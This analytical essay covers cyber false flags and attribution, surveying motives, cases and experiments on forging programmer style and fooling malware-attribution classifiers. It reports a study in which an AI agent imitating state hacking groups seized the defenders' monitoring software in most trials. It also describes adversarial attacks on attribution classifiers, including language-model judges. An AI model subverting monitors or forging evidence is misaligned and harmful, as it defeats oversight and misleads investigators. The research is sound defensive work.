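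A framer may also want to weaken public confidence in attribution. The Cipher Brief argues that in democracies a false flag can divide leaders over whom to respond to and how strongly, even when the intelligence services know the answer. In the blame game, public doubt could reduce the outcry over silence and make an accusation riskier. If n falls from 2 to 1 and C rises from 6 to 8, the threshold for blaming A rises from 40 to 58 per cent. After the Sony attack, outside experts doubted the American accusation of North Korea until the FBI released more evidence, even though the attack had involved no serious attempt to frame another country.

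Few states can attribute an attack with much confidence. Maurer (2017) suggests in *When States Pretend to Be Terrorists or Hacktivists in Cyberspace* that a state might therefore use a disguise that only one capable rival will see through. This would warn the rival without the public noticing. Such an attack has to stay small, or others will investigate it, so Maurer regards false flags as a tool of spies more than of armies.

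The remaining aim is to have something to point to when accused. Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade believe APT28 created the "Cyber Caliphate" partly for plausible deniability, according to SecurityWeek's report on their survey.

### Whether anyone can forge a whole operation

Those most concerned about false flags start from how easily digital evidence can be faked. Edwards and colleagues observe that anyone can copy, alter, create or delete a digital record, and that attackers can fake identities or make an attack look like an accident. SecurityWeek concludes that if false flags can misrepresent one hacking group, they can misrepresent any. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic APTs*, extend this from files to behaviour and argue that AI agents can now imitate the published habits of state groups closely enough for analysts to mistake the agents for the groups.

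Rid and Buchanan accept part of this. They call working hours easy to fake, and language traces relatively easy for a sophisticated forger. But they reject the idea that attackers can therefore stay anonymous, partly because governments have evidence beyond the files. They call the range of sources available to an investigator the "aperture". In the late 1990s, in a campaign known as Moonlight Maze, intruders took helmet designs, atmospheric data and much else from American military and research networks. Investigators began with the digital traces, then added intercepted communications, human sources and even old aerial images of suspect buildings, which they checked for recently installed communications equipment. They attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty, and a forged string would have made little difference.

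Private analysts occasionally find evidence of this quality too. In 2014 a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike traced the nickname "cpyy", used in several intrusions, to a man named Chen Ping. Chen's online photo album had a folder called "office", with pictures of military hats, equipment and nearby buildings. The researcher used these pictures to locate the headquarters of a Chinese army unit in Shanghai. To frame that unit in the same way, a forger would have had to fabricate a man's online life in advance and match it to a real building.

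Intruders also have to avoid mistakes everywhere, because a single slip may be enough to identify them. Rid and Buchanan see this as a reversal of the usual complaint that defenders must succeed every time and attackers only once. A forger must also keep the code, servers, working hours and choice of victims consistent with the same false author. If there are ten such traces and the forger independently gets each one right nine times in ten, the chance of a flawless forgery is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. But the investigator has to check all ten, because one who checks only three will find no mistake 73 per cent of the time.

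Thorough investigations are rare. Rid and Buchanan say that only states have the resources to attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty, and that a government's effort depends on how much damage the attack did. Jon Lindsay's 2015 study of the economics of attribution, as Edwards and colleagues summarise it, concludes that deterrence works for high-value targets, while investing in defence is wiser for lower-value ones. A mediocre forgery may therefore go undetected in a minor intrusion that nobody examines closely.

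Rid and Buchanan also concede that the most convincing published evidence came from operators' mistakes, that sophisticated adversaries make fewer of them, and that attackers learn from those that analysts publicise. They warn that investigators tend to find the culprit they expect. In their invented example, the Saudi government discovers that a few local Shia activists were behind an attack and assumes, without adequate evidence, that Iran directed them. A forger who frames the enemy a victim already suspects benefits from this bias as well as from that enemy's real record.

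The two sides disagree partly because they have different investigators in mind. The pessimists are close to right about a company or a classifier that has only the files, but less convincing about a major government investigating a serious attack. Egloff, in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, writes that states have become better at attribution and that, contrary to conventional wisdom, somebody has attributed much of the significant activity. That is reassuring only if most of those attributions are correct, which outsiders can't easily check. Some defenders try to give technical analysts a wider range of evidence. In interviews for *Cyber Attribution* (2020), British experts suggested outsourcing, building platforms for sharing information, forming teams from several disciplines and training technical staff in politics.

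### Why known cases give no success rate

Observers disagree about how often states use false flags. Baliga and colleagues call them "common" in cyber conflict, citing the survey by Bartholomew and Guerrero-Saade. The survey collects cases but gives no total number of operations to compare them with. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, told The Cipher Brief that there were "surprisingly few" false flags, that many of the known ones led back to Russia, and that a successful one takes more skill than people assume.

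Lewis's explanation is plausible, but the small number of known cases doesn't establish it. Analysts can list a false flag only after somebody has seen through it. A successful one appears in the records as an ordinary attack by the framed group. Suppose analysts have exposed 20 false flags. If they catch nine in ten, about 22 took place and two succeeded. If they catch one in ten, 200 took place and 180 succeeded. The list of 20 is the same either way, so we can't infer from it that false flags are rare or that they usually fail.

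The list also overrepresents spectacular attacks, because analysts work hardest on those. It may omit false flags that governments saw through but kept quiet about to protect their sources. And some entries may not be false flags at all, since borrowed code and private jokes can look like planted evidence, as the Wild Neutron and Duqu 2.0 cases showed.

Maurer gives the most defensible answer, that nobody has a comprehensive picture. In many cases it is still uncertain whether a state, a proxy or a private group was responsible, and he expects the truth about most operations to take years to emerge. The exceptions are the few operations that a major power investigates with all its resources, and those that leaks reveal. Leaks are especially useful because they can expose a deception that worked.

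### "It was a false flag" as a denial

Actual false flags also help states that have framed nobody. Baliga and colleagues note that a state can avoid responsibility by imitating another state or by claiming that another state imitated it. Making the claim is much easier because it requires no forgery.

Because China is an obvious suspect, others have a reason to make their attacks look Chinese, and Chinese officials can cite that reason when an accusation is true. In the early 2000s, hackers took Army helicopter specifications, Air Force flight-planning software and schematics for a NASA Mars orbiter in a series of intrusions later named Titan Rain. Investigators traced the intrusions to internet addresses in China, but the United States did not retaliate, and Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* gives the difficulty of attribution as the reason.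 In 2009, the researchers who uncovered GhostNet, a spying network based in China, listed as one possible explanation that another state was operating from Chinese territory to mislead observers.

In the model, each time a third party imitates China, Chinese traces become weaker evidence against China. The framed state risks punishment for attacks it didn't commit, but it also becomes harder to punish for its own.

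Security companies can unintentionally supply the material for such denials. After the Olympic Destroyer attack, which the US and British governments later attributed to the GRU, Cisco Talos warned that a guilty country might publicly cite an outside analyst's mistaken attribution as evidence of its innocence. Published analyses had linked the malware to North Korea and several Chinese groups, and the guilty country could have cited any of them.

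The United States and its allies had accused China of placing a group called Volt Typhoon inside American communications, energy, transport and water networks. In three reports between April and October 2024, a Chinese government body, the National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center, said US agencies had fabricated Volt Typhoon. The last report cited the CIA's Marble files as evidence that Americans insert foreign-language text into malware to frame others. Washington maintained its accusation. Marble's foreign text was probably only test data, and Volt Typhoon relied mainly on tools already present on its victims' computers, which left little malware in which to plant foreign text.

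Anyone accused on technical evidence can claim it was forged, so the claim carries little weight unless someone identifies a particular trace and explains what is wrong with it. Kaspersky did this in North Korea's case by showing that the Olympic wiper's header did not match its code.

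## Experiments in imitating another programmer or group

In an experiment, researchers know who wrote each program, so they can count how often a forgery succeeds. Known cases of false flags can't show this. Most experiments so far have used short programs from programming contests, not malware.

Researchers measure how often a forger hides, meaning the classifier no longer attributes the code to its true author, and how often the forger imitates, meaning the classifier attributes it to the person the forger chose. Imitation is at least as hard as hiding, because every successful imitation also hides the author. The difference between the two success rates matters because a false flag requires imitation.

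### Programmers copying each other's style

In an early study, *Recognizing and Imitating Programmer Style*, Simko, Zettlemoyer and Kohno (2018) recruited 28 programmers as forgers. Each studied entries by two people in Google Code Jam, a contest in which everyone solves the same problems, then altered a program by one of them to look like the other's work. The forgers knew nothing about how the attribution classifier worked. The researchers discarded two attempts that changed what the program did, leaving 27 forgeries.

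The classifier, one of the best methods published at the time, was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. The researchers trained it to choose among 5, 20 or 50 contestants. On unaltered code, its precision (the share of its answers that were right) fell from 100 per cent with five contestants to 82 per cent with 50.

On the first try, 61 per cent of the forgeries passed as the chosen person's work. This rose to 70 per cent after the forgers tested their work against the classifier and revised it. The same forgeries hid the true author 73 per cent of the time at first and 80 per cent after revision. Every forger was also trying to imitate someone, so these last two figures probably understate how easy hiding is.

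Most forgers made shallow changes. They renamed variables, copied whole lines from the other person's programs and changed the libraries the program loaded, but hardly anyone changed how the program solved the problem. These changes were enough to fool the classifier because more than half of its features contained a variable name, a constant or the name of a function or macro. Analysts usually receive malware in compiled form, without most of its variable names, so neither the classifier's use of those names nor the forgers' renaming applies directly to it.

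Simko and colleagues also tested 21 other programmers as analysts. Each saw 12 programs, four of them forgeries, and judged whether a particular contestant had written them. The analysts judged 93 per cent of the genuine programs correctly, but the forgeries fooled them 57 per cent of the time. The researchers then warned them that some programs might be forgeries and had them judge the same 12 again. The forgeries now fooled them only 24 per cent of the time, but their accuracy on genuine programs fell to 76 per cent.

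The improvement is smaller than it looks. In the second round the participants could answer that the contestant had written the program, had not written it, or that it was a forgery, and the researchers counted either of the last two answers as correct for a forged program. Random guessing would therefore have been correct for half of the forgeries before the warning and two thirds after it. When the participants were later shown a genuine program beside a forged one and asked which was forged, they did no better than chance.

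Warning analysts about forgeries can also lead to more errors overall when forgeries are rare. If five programs in 100 were forged, then at the study's rates warned analysts would judge about four of the five correctly, compared with two for unwarned analysts, but they would misjudge about 23 of the 95 genuine programs instead of seven.

Some participants used a better method than general suspicion, which was to look for copied features that the program didn't use. One noticed that a program loaded the library for "assert" statements, which check for errors, but contained none, and called it "a sloppy imitation". Kaspersky used a similar method to show that the Olympic Destroyer header was fake, since it listed tools that had not been used to build the program.

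### Borrowed exploits at a hacking contest

In a capture-the-flag contest, each team defends a server running deliberately flawed programs and attacks the other teams' servers to steal digital tokens. The organisers of the 2013 contest at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, recorded the traffic between all 20 teams, so there is no doubt about who attacked whom. Another early study, *Cyber-Deception and Attribution in Capture-the-Flag Exercises* (Nunes, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2015), extracted about 10 million attacks from the recordings.

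Teams could watch the traffic arriving at their own servers, so a team that used an exploit against a rival might find the rival using it minutes later. Nunes and colleagues call an attack deceptive if several teams used the same payload against the same target. Just under 35 per cent of the distinct attacks met this definition, and almost 90 per cent of all attacks were copies launched by teams other than the one that first used the payload.

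The researchers trained classifiers on counts of the bytes and processor instructions in each payload, using the first 90 per cent of the attacks on each team, and tested them on the last 10 per cent. The best classifier identified the right attacker 37 per cent of the time, against 5 per cent for random guessing. Most of its errors involved reused payloads, whose senders it could not tell apart because every copy has the same counts. Turla's use of Iranian malware creates the same problem.

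Knowing who used a payload first didn't help much. Accuracy fell to 34 per cent when Nunes and colleagues kept only the first user's copies in the training data, and rose to 42 per cent when they kept copies from the three teams that had used each payload most.

Nunes, Shakarian and colleagues raised accuracy to 62 per cent in *Argumentation Models for Cyber Attribution* (2016) by adding rules about behaviour, which narrowed the list of suspects before the classifier chose among them. One rule favoured the team that had most often used the payload, and another favoured teams that usually reused captured exploits about as quickly as this attacker had. The rules left the true attacker on the list 78 per cent of the time, so no classifier could have scored higher than that with the same lists.

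Some of the rules would be dangerous outside the contest. One ruled out the first team to use a payload as the attacker whenever several teams had used it, which made sense in the contest because nine attacks in ten were copies. Applied to state malware, the rule would clear Lazarus of every attack that used a tool it had used first and others had copied.

Teams at DEF CON mostly reused exploits because they worked, not as false flags, and they won no points for getting a rival blamed. Nunes and colleagues planned their own contest to encourage deception, presumably because DEF CON had given teams little reason to deceive anyone.

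### Automatic rewriting of source code and compiled programs

Software can automate the imitation of another programmer. In an early study, *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019) built a tool that rewrites source code without changing what the program does, for instance by replacing one kind of loop with another. After each change, the tool uses the scores the classifier gives each author to guide its search for a short series of changes that produces the attribution the attacker wants.

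The tests used 1,632 Code Jam programs by 204 people who had all solved the same eight problems. The tool attacked two classifiers, which had correctly identified who wrote unaltered programs 90 and 88 per cent of the time. To measure imitation, the tool disguised the programs of each of 20 people as the work of each of the other 19.

The tool's success rate depended on the information available to it. With two samples of the target's code, it made its programs pass as the target's work 77 per cent of the time against one classifier and 81 per cent against the other. Without any samples, the rates were 71 and 69 per cent. The hardest test used only one classifier and hid its scores, so the tool had to rely on a substitute trained on other files. It succeeded 52 per cent of the time. This figure is the most relevant to state malware, because a forger may have no way to query a security company's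 private tools.

The disguises were hard to see. Most changed ten lines or fewer, in files that averaged 74. Fifteen students and professionals, told that half of the programs had been modified, sorted them correctly 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 50 per cent. Some programmers had styles that were much easier to copy than others, and almost anyone's code could be made to pass as theirs. Two of the 20 were hard to imitate well enough to fool one of the classifiers. This variation fits the prediction by Baliga and colleagues that a forger will prefer to frame a state that is easy to copy.

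*RoPGen* (2022) describes a more direct method. It compares the coding habits visible in the forger's and the target's programs, such as how each names variables, and changes the forger's to match where they differ.

Compiled programs are harder to alter than source code, because one wrong byte can stop them from running. In another early experiment, Meng, Miller and Jha (2018, *Adversarial Binaries for Authorship Identification*) altered compiled Code Jam programs. They assumed that the forger knew everything about the classifier, and they varied the number of candidate authors. The table compares their results with those for source code.

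| Study | Code and forger | Candidate authors | Accuracy on unaltered code | Hiding succeeded | Imitation succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simko and colleagues, 2018 | Source code, people | 5 to 50 | 82 to 100% (precision) | 80% | 70% |
| Quiring and colleagues, 2019 | Source code, software with samples of the target's code | 204 | 88 to 90% | 99% | 77 to 81% |
| Meng and colleagues, 2018 | Compiled code, software | 5 | 100% | 88% | 88% |
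| Meng and colleagues, 2018 | Compiled code, software | 30 | 89% | 98% | 47% |
| Meng and colleagues, 2018 | Compiled code, software | 100 | 82% | 100% | 14% |

In Meng and colleagues' experiments with compiled programs, hiding the author became easier as the number of candidates grew, because any wrong answer from the classifier counted as success, while imitation became harder, because the classifier had to pick one particular person from a larger group. Averaged over all the group sizes they tried, hiding succeeded 96 per cent of the time and imitation 46 per cent.

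A better tool might narrow that gap. Theirs changed only features that describe machine instructions, and about a third of the failed imitations failed because it couldn't alter other features, such as those describing the program's overall structure. They also compiled the programs without optimisation, which rearranges code to make it faster, whereas most released software is optimised. However, the rewriting tool left extra sections and odd jumps in the altered programs. An analyst could notice these, although some legitimate programs contain them too.

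Newer methods of attribution use language models. Choi, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *I Can Find You in Seconds!*, gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro pairs of Code Jam programs and asked whether the same person had written both. One program in each pair had been rewritten with the method of Quiring and colleagues or that of *RoPGen*. Depending on the model, rewriting method and prompt, hiding the author worked in 44 to 88% of cases, and imitating another programmer in only 3 to 26%.

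Part of this apparently strong resistance to false flags comes from how rarely the models answer "same author". With the simplest prompt, Gemini gave that answer for only 21 of 200 pairs rewritten by the 2019 method, although it was correct for half of them. A model that almost always answers "different" is hard to fool by imitation, but programmers who disguise their own style can very easily avoid being matched to their other work. The rewriting tools had also not been tuned against either model. When Choi and colleagues added a warning that some samples might be disguised, GPT-4o's accuracy on the 2019 method rose by between 2.5 and 5 points, but the warning made little difference elsewhere.

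Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025), in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, tested only hiding a programmer's own style, not imitating someone else's. They trained seven language models on code by 463 developers. Disguised code fooled six of them less often than it fooled an older neural network, which it fooled 42 per cent of the time. Disguises that changed more of the code worked better.

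### Contest code compared with malware

These experiments tested a subtler kind of forgery than the known cases involve. Quiring and colleagues did not let the attacker paste in the target's own code, because that is easy to detect. Real forgers have copied from their targets, as with the header in Olympic Destroyer. Copying doesn't require learning anybody's style, so the success rates above are a poor guide to how often it would work.

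Attackers who do imitate a style could be more or less successful than the forgers in these experiments. Changing ten lines of a 74-line program alters a large part of it. State malware may be harder to forge because it can have many components written by several people, and the forger would have to keep all of them consistent. But an intelligence service has trained staff and plenty of time. Simko and colleagues consider their figures a conservative estimate because their forgers had no training. GRU officers, by contrast, allegedly studied Lazarus's malware before the Olympic attack.

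Classification was also easier in these experiments than it would be with malware. Every contest program was labelled with its real author, and because everyone solved the same problems, a classifier had to learn style. Malware collections contain wrong labels, as when the NCSC credited Iranian code to Turla, and a classifier trained on them may learn what a group's programs do instead of how its programmers write. Accuracy is lower on everyday code even when nobody is trying to mislead the classifier. On C++ programs from the code-sharing site GitHub, Choi and colleagues' two models identified the right author out of 500 about 65 per cent of the time, given one sample of each author's code.

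The number of candidates matters too. ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intrusion techniques and the groups that use them, covers more than 140 groups, according to Balassone and colleagues. If the trend Meng and colleagues found also holds for groups, a forger would find it hard to make a classifier name a particular group when there are 140 candidates, but easy when there are five. Simko and colleagues' results point slightly the other way, since imitation succeeded 67 per cent of the time with five candidates and 73 per cent with 50. However, that is a difference of about two forgeries, and their forgers imitated the contestants with the most training data, whom a random forest may name more often.

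### AI agents playing state groups

Language models can also imitate a person's writing, with mixed success, which matters for the text that surrounds malware, such as phishing emails. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) reports that asking a model to write like a given person did not fool established verification methods. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) reports that more elaborate attacks with open-source models have succeeded up to 92 per cent of the time at hiding an author and up to 78 per cent of the time at impersonating one.

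In June 2026, Balassone and colleagues reported 20 trials testing whether AI agents could imitate a whole group's way of operating. In each trial, Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a test network while another AI agent defended it. The researchers told the attacker to behave like APT28, APT29, APT41, Sandworm or Lazarus, using instructions from that group's ATT&CK page. Ten trials used a simulated company network, and the attackers got in every time. The other ten used a better-segmented military network, which stopped nearly all the attackers at its edge, so those trials produced little behaviour to compare.

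On the company network, the share of the agents' techniques that appeared in the assigned group's ATT&CK profile ranged from 55 per cent for Lazarus (21 of 38) to 80 per cent for APT29 (33 of 41). The researchers conclude from this that analysts could plausibly mistake the agents for the real groups.

The percentages don't show that an agent playing Lazarus looked like Lazarus. The agents started every trial with the same basic techniques, and all five profiles include them. Each technique therefore counted as a match for the assigned group, although it would have matched the other four just as well. To show a resemblance to Lazarus in particular, the researchers would need to compare the agent's behaviour with all five profiles and find that Lazarus fitted clearly best. Even an agent with no assigned group might match a broad profile fairly well.

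Across the trials, the agents also used only 4 to 34 per cent of the techniques that their assigned profile included and the networks allowed. They wrote no custom malware, sent their commands without encryption and made no attempt to erase forensic evidence, though several of the real groups are known for such precautions. In eight of the ten company trials they took control of the defenders' monitoring software, a technique that isn't in any of the profiles. Balassone and colleagues write that the agents' traces "bear little resemblance to their assigned profiles" and that the imitation is "too generic".

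A generic attack is closer to hiding than to imitation. A careful analyst who saw the same behaviour under all five profiles should answer "unknown" and not name Lazarus. An analyst who already suspects one group and checks only that group's profile is more likely to be misled, because a match of 55 per cent or more could look like confirmation. The 20 trials measured how far the attackers got, how well they matched ATT&CK and how soon the defender noticed them, but not what a human analyst would have concluded. A better test would give analysts unlabelled records of real intrusions and of the agents' attacks and ask them to name the group.

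The match partly measures how well the model followed instructions, because the ATT&CK pages supplied both the agents' instructions and the answer key. The same model drafted the list of techniques used in each trial, and a person then checked the list against the logs. All 20 trials used the same attacking model and supporting software. In a preliminary test with different software, the researchers reproduced distinctive behaviour for only APT28 and APT29.

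The four lead authors work for Alias Robotics, which sells AI systems for cybersecurity, and one of its models served as a defender in half of the trials. Another author works for the company that provided the test networks. The paper declares no competing interests. These ties are no reason to doubt the counts, but the title claims a "collapse" of attribution by TTPs (a group's operating habits), which goes well beyond the counts in a way that suits a company selling such agents.

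The similarity between the agents may matter more than their skill at imitation. Balassone and colleagues cite a Google report of at least five malware families, linked to APT28 and other attackers, that use language models to write or disguise code while running. If many groups rely on the same few models, their coding habits will probably become more alike. Analysts would find it harder to identify a group, but a forger would also have fewer distinctive habits to copy.

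Test networks also leave out much of what analysts look at in a real intrusion. The researchers gave each agent a way in and a list of objectives, and ended the trial after about six hours. The agents didn't have to pick a victim that the framed group would plausibly target, or spend months maintaining servers consistent with its past campaigns.

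## How attribution classifiers perform, with and without an attacker

Programs from coding contests come with their authors' names, but researchers training a classifier on state malware have to take the names from analysts' verdicts. They also have far fewer samples, and some malware authors may have wanted to mislead the analysts.

### From labelled samples to a country

A malware classifier learns from files that analysts have attributed. Researchers give each file a label, such as "APT28" or "Russia", and describe it with a list of numbers called features, which might record the Windows functions it calls or the words it contains. During training, the classifier adjusts its internal settings until it can usually predict the labels from the features. It then computes a score for each label when given a new file and, in the simplest design, outputs the highest-scoring one. Researchers measure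 its accuracy on files kept out of training.

In *DeepAPT*, an early attempt to attribute malware to countries, Rosenberg, Sicard and David (2017) trained a neural network to tell Russian state malware from Chinese. They ran each file in Cuckoo Sandbox, which opens suspicious files on an isolated computer and produces a report. The report covers the file's metadata and the requests the program made to Windows, including details such as the names of files it opened. They treated the reports as plain words, ignoring their layout. They dropped the words that appeared in every report and kept the 50,000 most common of the rest. They then represented each file as 50,000 yes/no values, each recording whether a particular word appeared in its report.

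Rosenberg and colleagues trained the network on 3,200 files, half from each of two countries, and tested it on another 1,000. No malware family (a set of related versions of one program) appeared in both sets, so the network could not score well just by recognising a newer version of something it had seen. It was right 94.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They concluded that two hacking units in the same country work more like each other than like a unit in the other country.

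A year later, Rosenberg, Sicard and David (2018), in *End-to-End Deep Neural Networks and Transfer Learning for Automatic Analysis*, reported 98.6 per cent accuracy with the same numbers of files, and this time they listed the families. The training files came from four families and the test files from only two, the Chinese Derusbi and the Russian Havex, with 500 files each. Files in one family resemble each other closely, so the network in effect made two decisions, and random guessing would get both right one time in four. The result is therefore weak evidence that countries have their own styles of writing malware.

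The choice of test families rules out the possibility that the network simply learned to associate remote control with China. Derusbi and Havex are both remote-control programs, and the only such programs in the training data were Chinese, so a network relying on that association would have misclassified Havex. The network could still have used some other accidental difference between the families, such as when they were written.

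### A planted word as a feature

A foreign word planted in a program can become one of those 50,000 answers. The FOCUSFJORD malware, for example, stored its settings under Farsi names in the Windows registry, and a sandbox report would normally list such names when a program creates them. Suppose a word appears in 20 per cent of the Russian training files and 1 per cent of the Chinese ones. A simple classifier that weighs each word separately will multiply the odds of Russia over China by 20 whenever it finds that word, whoever put it there. A neural network combines words in more complicated ways, but its input also shows only that the word is present, not whether the grammar is right.

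A word outside the list of 50,000 has no effect, so this kind of classifier is more vulnerable to text copied from a known group's malware than to foreign text that a forger makes up.

Rosenberg and colleagues also examined which features mattered most. As they expected, these included Windows function calls and the addresses of command-and-control servers. They were surprised to find some apparently meaningless numbers, which turned out to be the sizes of the part of a file that held the encrypted payload. Those sizes identified one malware family. An analyst might have overlooked them, so learning features automatically has an advantage over selecting them by hand. But a group that deployed another group's malware would reproduce the sizes exactly.

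Rosenberg and colleagues warned in 2017 that states might add foreign-language strings or data from published malware to encourage a false attribution. They also thought a state could, with great difficulty, use a neural network to alter its malware until the classifier named another country. In 2018 they added that harmless extra function calls might mislead the classifier. They tested none of these methods. The only gap they mention in the 2018 samples is malware that recognises the sandbox and quits, so they could not tell whether the network would still work on the short report this produces. The accuracy rates of 94.6 and 98.6 per cent are for files whose apparent origin analysts had accepted, or whose disguise they believed they had seen through.

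### Groups the classifier has never seen

A classifier that must choose from a fixed list of authors will name the wrong one when the true author isn't on the list. DeepAPT, for example, would have to label a North Korean program Russian or Chinese. *High-Precision APT Malware Attribution with Out-of-Scope Resilience* (Williams, Sobey and Karafili, 2026) compared 17 earlier approaches to malware attribution and found that only one team had tested its classifier on out-of-scope samples, which come from groups absent from the training data.

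Williams and colleagues measured how missing groups in the training data affect a classifier. They used APTMalware, a public collection of about 3,600 samples from 12 groups, ranging from 32 samples for APT19 to 961 for the Gorgon Group. An ordinary classifier trained on all 12 groups had a precision of 91 per cent. When they removed one group at a time from the training data but kept its samples in the test set, precision fell to an average of 78 per cent.

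Precision fell furthest, to 54 per cent, when the classifier was trained without the Gorgon Group's samples. MITRE, which runs the ATT&CK catalogue, suspects that the group is based in Pakistan. The classifier attributed many of the group's 193 test samples to APT28 or APT29, which MITRE links to Russia. Anyone who trusted those results would have blamed Russia for suspected Pakistani malware, although nobody had planted false evidence.

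Williams and colleagues replaced the single classifier with a series of yes/no classifiers, each of which decides whether a sample belongs to one particular group. The most reliable runs first, and the first to accept the sample determines its group. If none accepts it, the system abstains. They preferred this to taking the highest score because scores from different classifiers are hard to compare. A lax classifier for a group with few samples could give a higher score than a more reliable one.

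They built a broad version, meant to attribute as many samples as possible, and a strict version, which attributes a sample only when the evidence is strong.

| Classifier | Samples from known groups that it names | Precision when it knows all 12 groups | Samples from an unseen group that it refuses, on average | Gorgon Group samples that it refuses when the group is unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
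| Ordinary | 100% | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| Broad, with abstention | 92% | 95% | 45% | 34% |
| Strict, with abstention | 79% | 98% | 88% | 53% |

The strict version is the better choice if a wrong accusation would do serious harm, but it still attributed almost half of the Gorgon samples to another group, often APT28. Before that test, its APT28 classifier had found only 40 per cent of APT28's test samples but had never accepted one from another known group. A classifier that makes no false accusations among known groups can therefore still make them when it meets an unknown one. The Gorgon Group also supplied more than a quarter of the collection, so removing it may have left the other classifiers with too few samples from outside their own group to learn from.

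In a harder test, Williams and colleagues merged APTMalware with a second collection and trained only on the 12 largest groups. Samples from 60 other groups made up 87 per cent of the test set. The strict version rejected 94 per cent of these samples and assigned a group to 70 per cent of those from the 12 training groups. Williams and colleagues report 92 per cent precision and 95 per cent accuracy on the samples it classified.

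Those last two figures make the classifier's answers look more reliable than they were. In every 1,000 test samples, 870 came from unseen groups, and the classifier wrongly named a group for 6 per cent of them, or about 52. The other 130 came from known groups, and it named about 91, nearly all correctly. So about 53 of its 143 answers, more than a third, were wrong. The published 95 per cent fits if it counts correct refusals as correct answers, which may explain the difference.

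The error rate depends heavily on what share of the samples come from groups the classifier wasn't trained on. When Williams and colleagues trained on more groups, so that only 42 per cent of the test samples were out of scope, the same calculation gives about 9 per cent wrong names. A security company can't know the out-of-scope share in advance, because it doesn't know how many active groups it has never identified.

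Abstention is a good defence against unfamiliar malware, but a forger tries to make malware look familiar. Kaspersky's similarity system found a 100 per cent match between Lazarus and the Olympic Destroyer wiper, and a match like that would pass even a strict threshold. Williams and colleagues did not test deliberate deception, but they compared several ways of describing a file. The best for their data represents the meaning of the file's strings as numbers, and strings are among the easiest evidence to plant.

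### Attacks on the classifier itself

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RoMA*, tested how classifiers perform when an attacker alters malware to defeat them. They extended the APTMalware list to build AMG18, a collection of 6,360 Windows samples from 18 groups, ranging from 102 samples for APT30 to 1,428 for APT17. One of the classifiers they tested was MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, so it doesn't need hand-picked features.

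MalConv attributed 90 per cent of unaltered samples to the right group. Sun and colleagues used a standard attack that calculates which changes would increase the network's error most and makes them in 50 small steps. Accuracy fell to 1.7 per cent, worse than guessing at random among 18 groups.

The attacker in this test had a large advantage because it knew the network's design and all its internal settings. A state would rarely know that much about a security company's private software, although it could download a published classifier, such as the one Sun and colleagues released.

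The attacker also counted any wrong group as a success. A false flag has to make the classifier name one particular wrong group, which was much harder in the experiments with compiled contest programs. The fall to 1.7 per cent therefore shows how easily an expert attacker can hide from this network, but not how often the same attacker could frame Lazarus.

The attacker was weaker than a real forger in one respect, because it could change only bytes that don't affect what the program does, such as unused gaps and padding at the end of the file. This kept the malware working, but the attacker couldn't copy a function from another group or run another group's tools.

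Sun and colleagues defended the network with adversarial training, which means adding altered samples to the training data with their correct labels. One form takes little compute because it alters each training sample in a single step, but attackers usually beat it by taking many steps. Another form uses several steps in training too, which takes more compute. RoMA keeps the single step but adds stored patterns of change that the network has learned from other samples. It also trains the network to give an altered sample the same answer as the original, and to keep samples from different groups far apart in its internal representation.

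| Training method | Accuracy on unaltered samples | Accuracy after the 50-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training (MalConv) | 90% | 2% |
| Single-step | 88% | 10% |
| Four-step | 90% | 37% |
| RoMA | 91% | 80% |

RoMA took less than half as long to train as the four-step method. The stored patterns mattered most, since accuracy under attack fell to 14 per cent without them. RoMA's accuracy was still 79 per cent when Sun and colleagues lengthened the attack to 70 steps. Against a second type of attack, which cut the unprotected network's accuracy to 24 per cent, every adversarial training method kept accuracy above 84 per cent.

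This is strong evidence that a classifier can learn to ignore meaningless bytes, but much weaker evidence about false flags, because planted artefacts carry meaning. The attack wrote calculated values into places that Windows mostly ignores, whereas whoever forged the Olympic Destroyer header copied a genuine block from a Lazarus file. Adversarial training might also make a network less sensitive to a copied header, but Sun and colleagues did not test copied headers, strings or code. Copied strings or code would be real evidence for the wrong group.

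### Errors in the training labels

All these accuracy figures measure agreement with labels that record analysts' conclusions. DeepAPT's labels came from published manual analyses. The labels that Sun and colleagues added to AMG18 came from public threat repositories, and analysts at a Chinese security company checked the collection's labels.

An analyst's mistake can therefore affect both training and testing. For example, if the training and test sets both contained the early label that attributed Neuron to Turla, a classifier would score higher for repeating the mistake than for correctly answering "Iran".

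A successful false flag can also distort later attributions, because the sample enters the training data labelled as the framed group's work. The classifier may then learn to associate habits the forger failed to disguise with that group. It could later attribute another of the forger's samples to the same group, even if the forger planted nothing in it.

Nobody knows how many labels are wrong, so nobody can correct the published accuracy figures for label errors. For example, if a classifier agrees with the labels 95 per cent of the time, and 90 per cent of the labels are right, its true accuracy could be from 85 to 95 per cent. It will be near the bottom of that range if the classifier has learned the analysts' mistakes.

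Williams and colleagues found 514 samples that appeared in both of their collections, and 99 per cent of these had matching labels. This suggests that clerical errors were rare, but it doesn't show that the labels are true, since both collections may rely on the same company reports.

The two collections also used different names for some groups, so Williams and colleagues had to decide which names referred to the same group. They appear to have merged Winnti, which has 387 samples in APTMalware, into APT41, since Winnti is missing from the lists of the largest groups in the combined data. This removes an ambiguity from the data, but the classifier then can't distinguish the two even if they are different teams.

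*A Comprehensive Survey of Advanced Persistent Threat Attribution* (Rani, Saha and Shukla, 2024) describes manual attribution as open to subjectivity and bias, and lists less human error and bias among the benefits of automation. A classifier applies the same rule to every sample, which a tired analyst may not. But if analysts have tended to blame the usual suspect, a classifier trained on their labels will do the same, more consistently and on more samples.

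### Language models as attribution analysts

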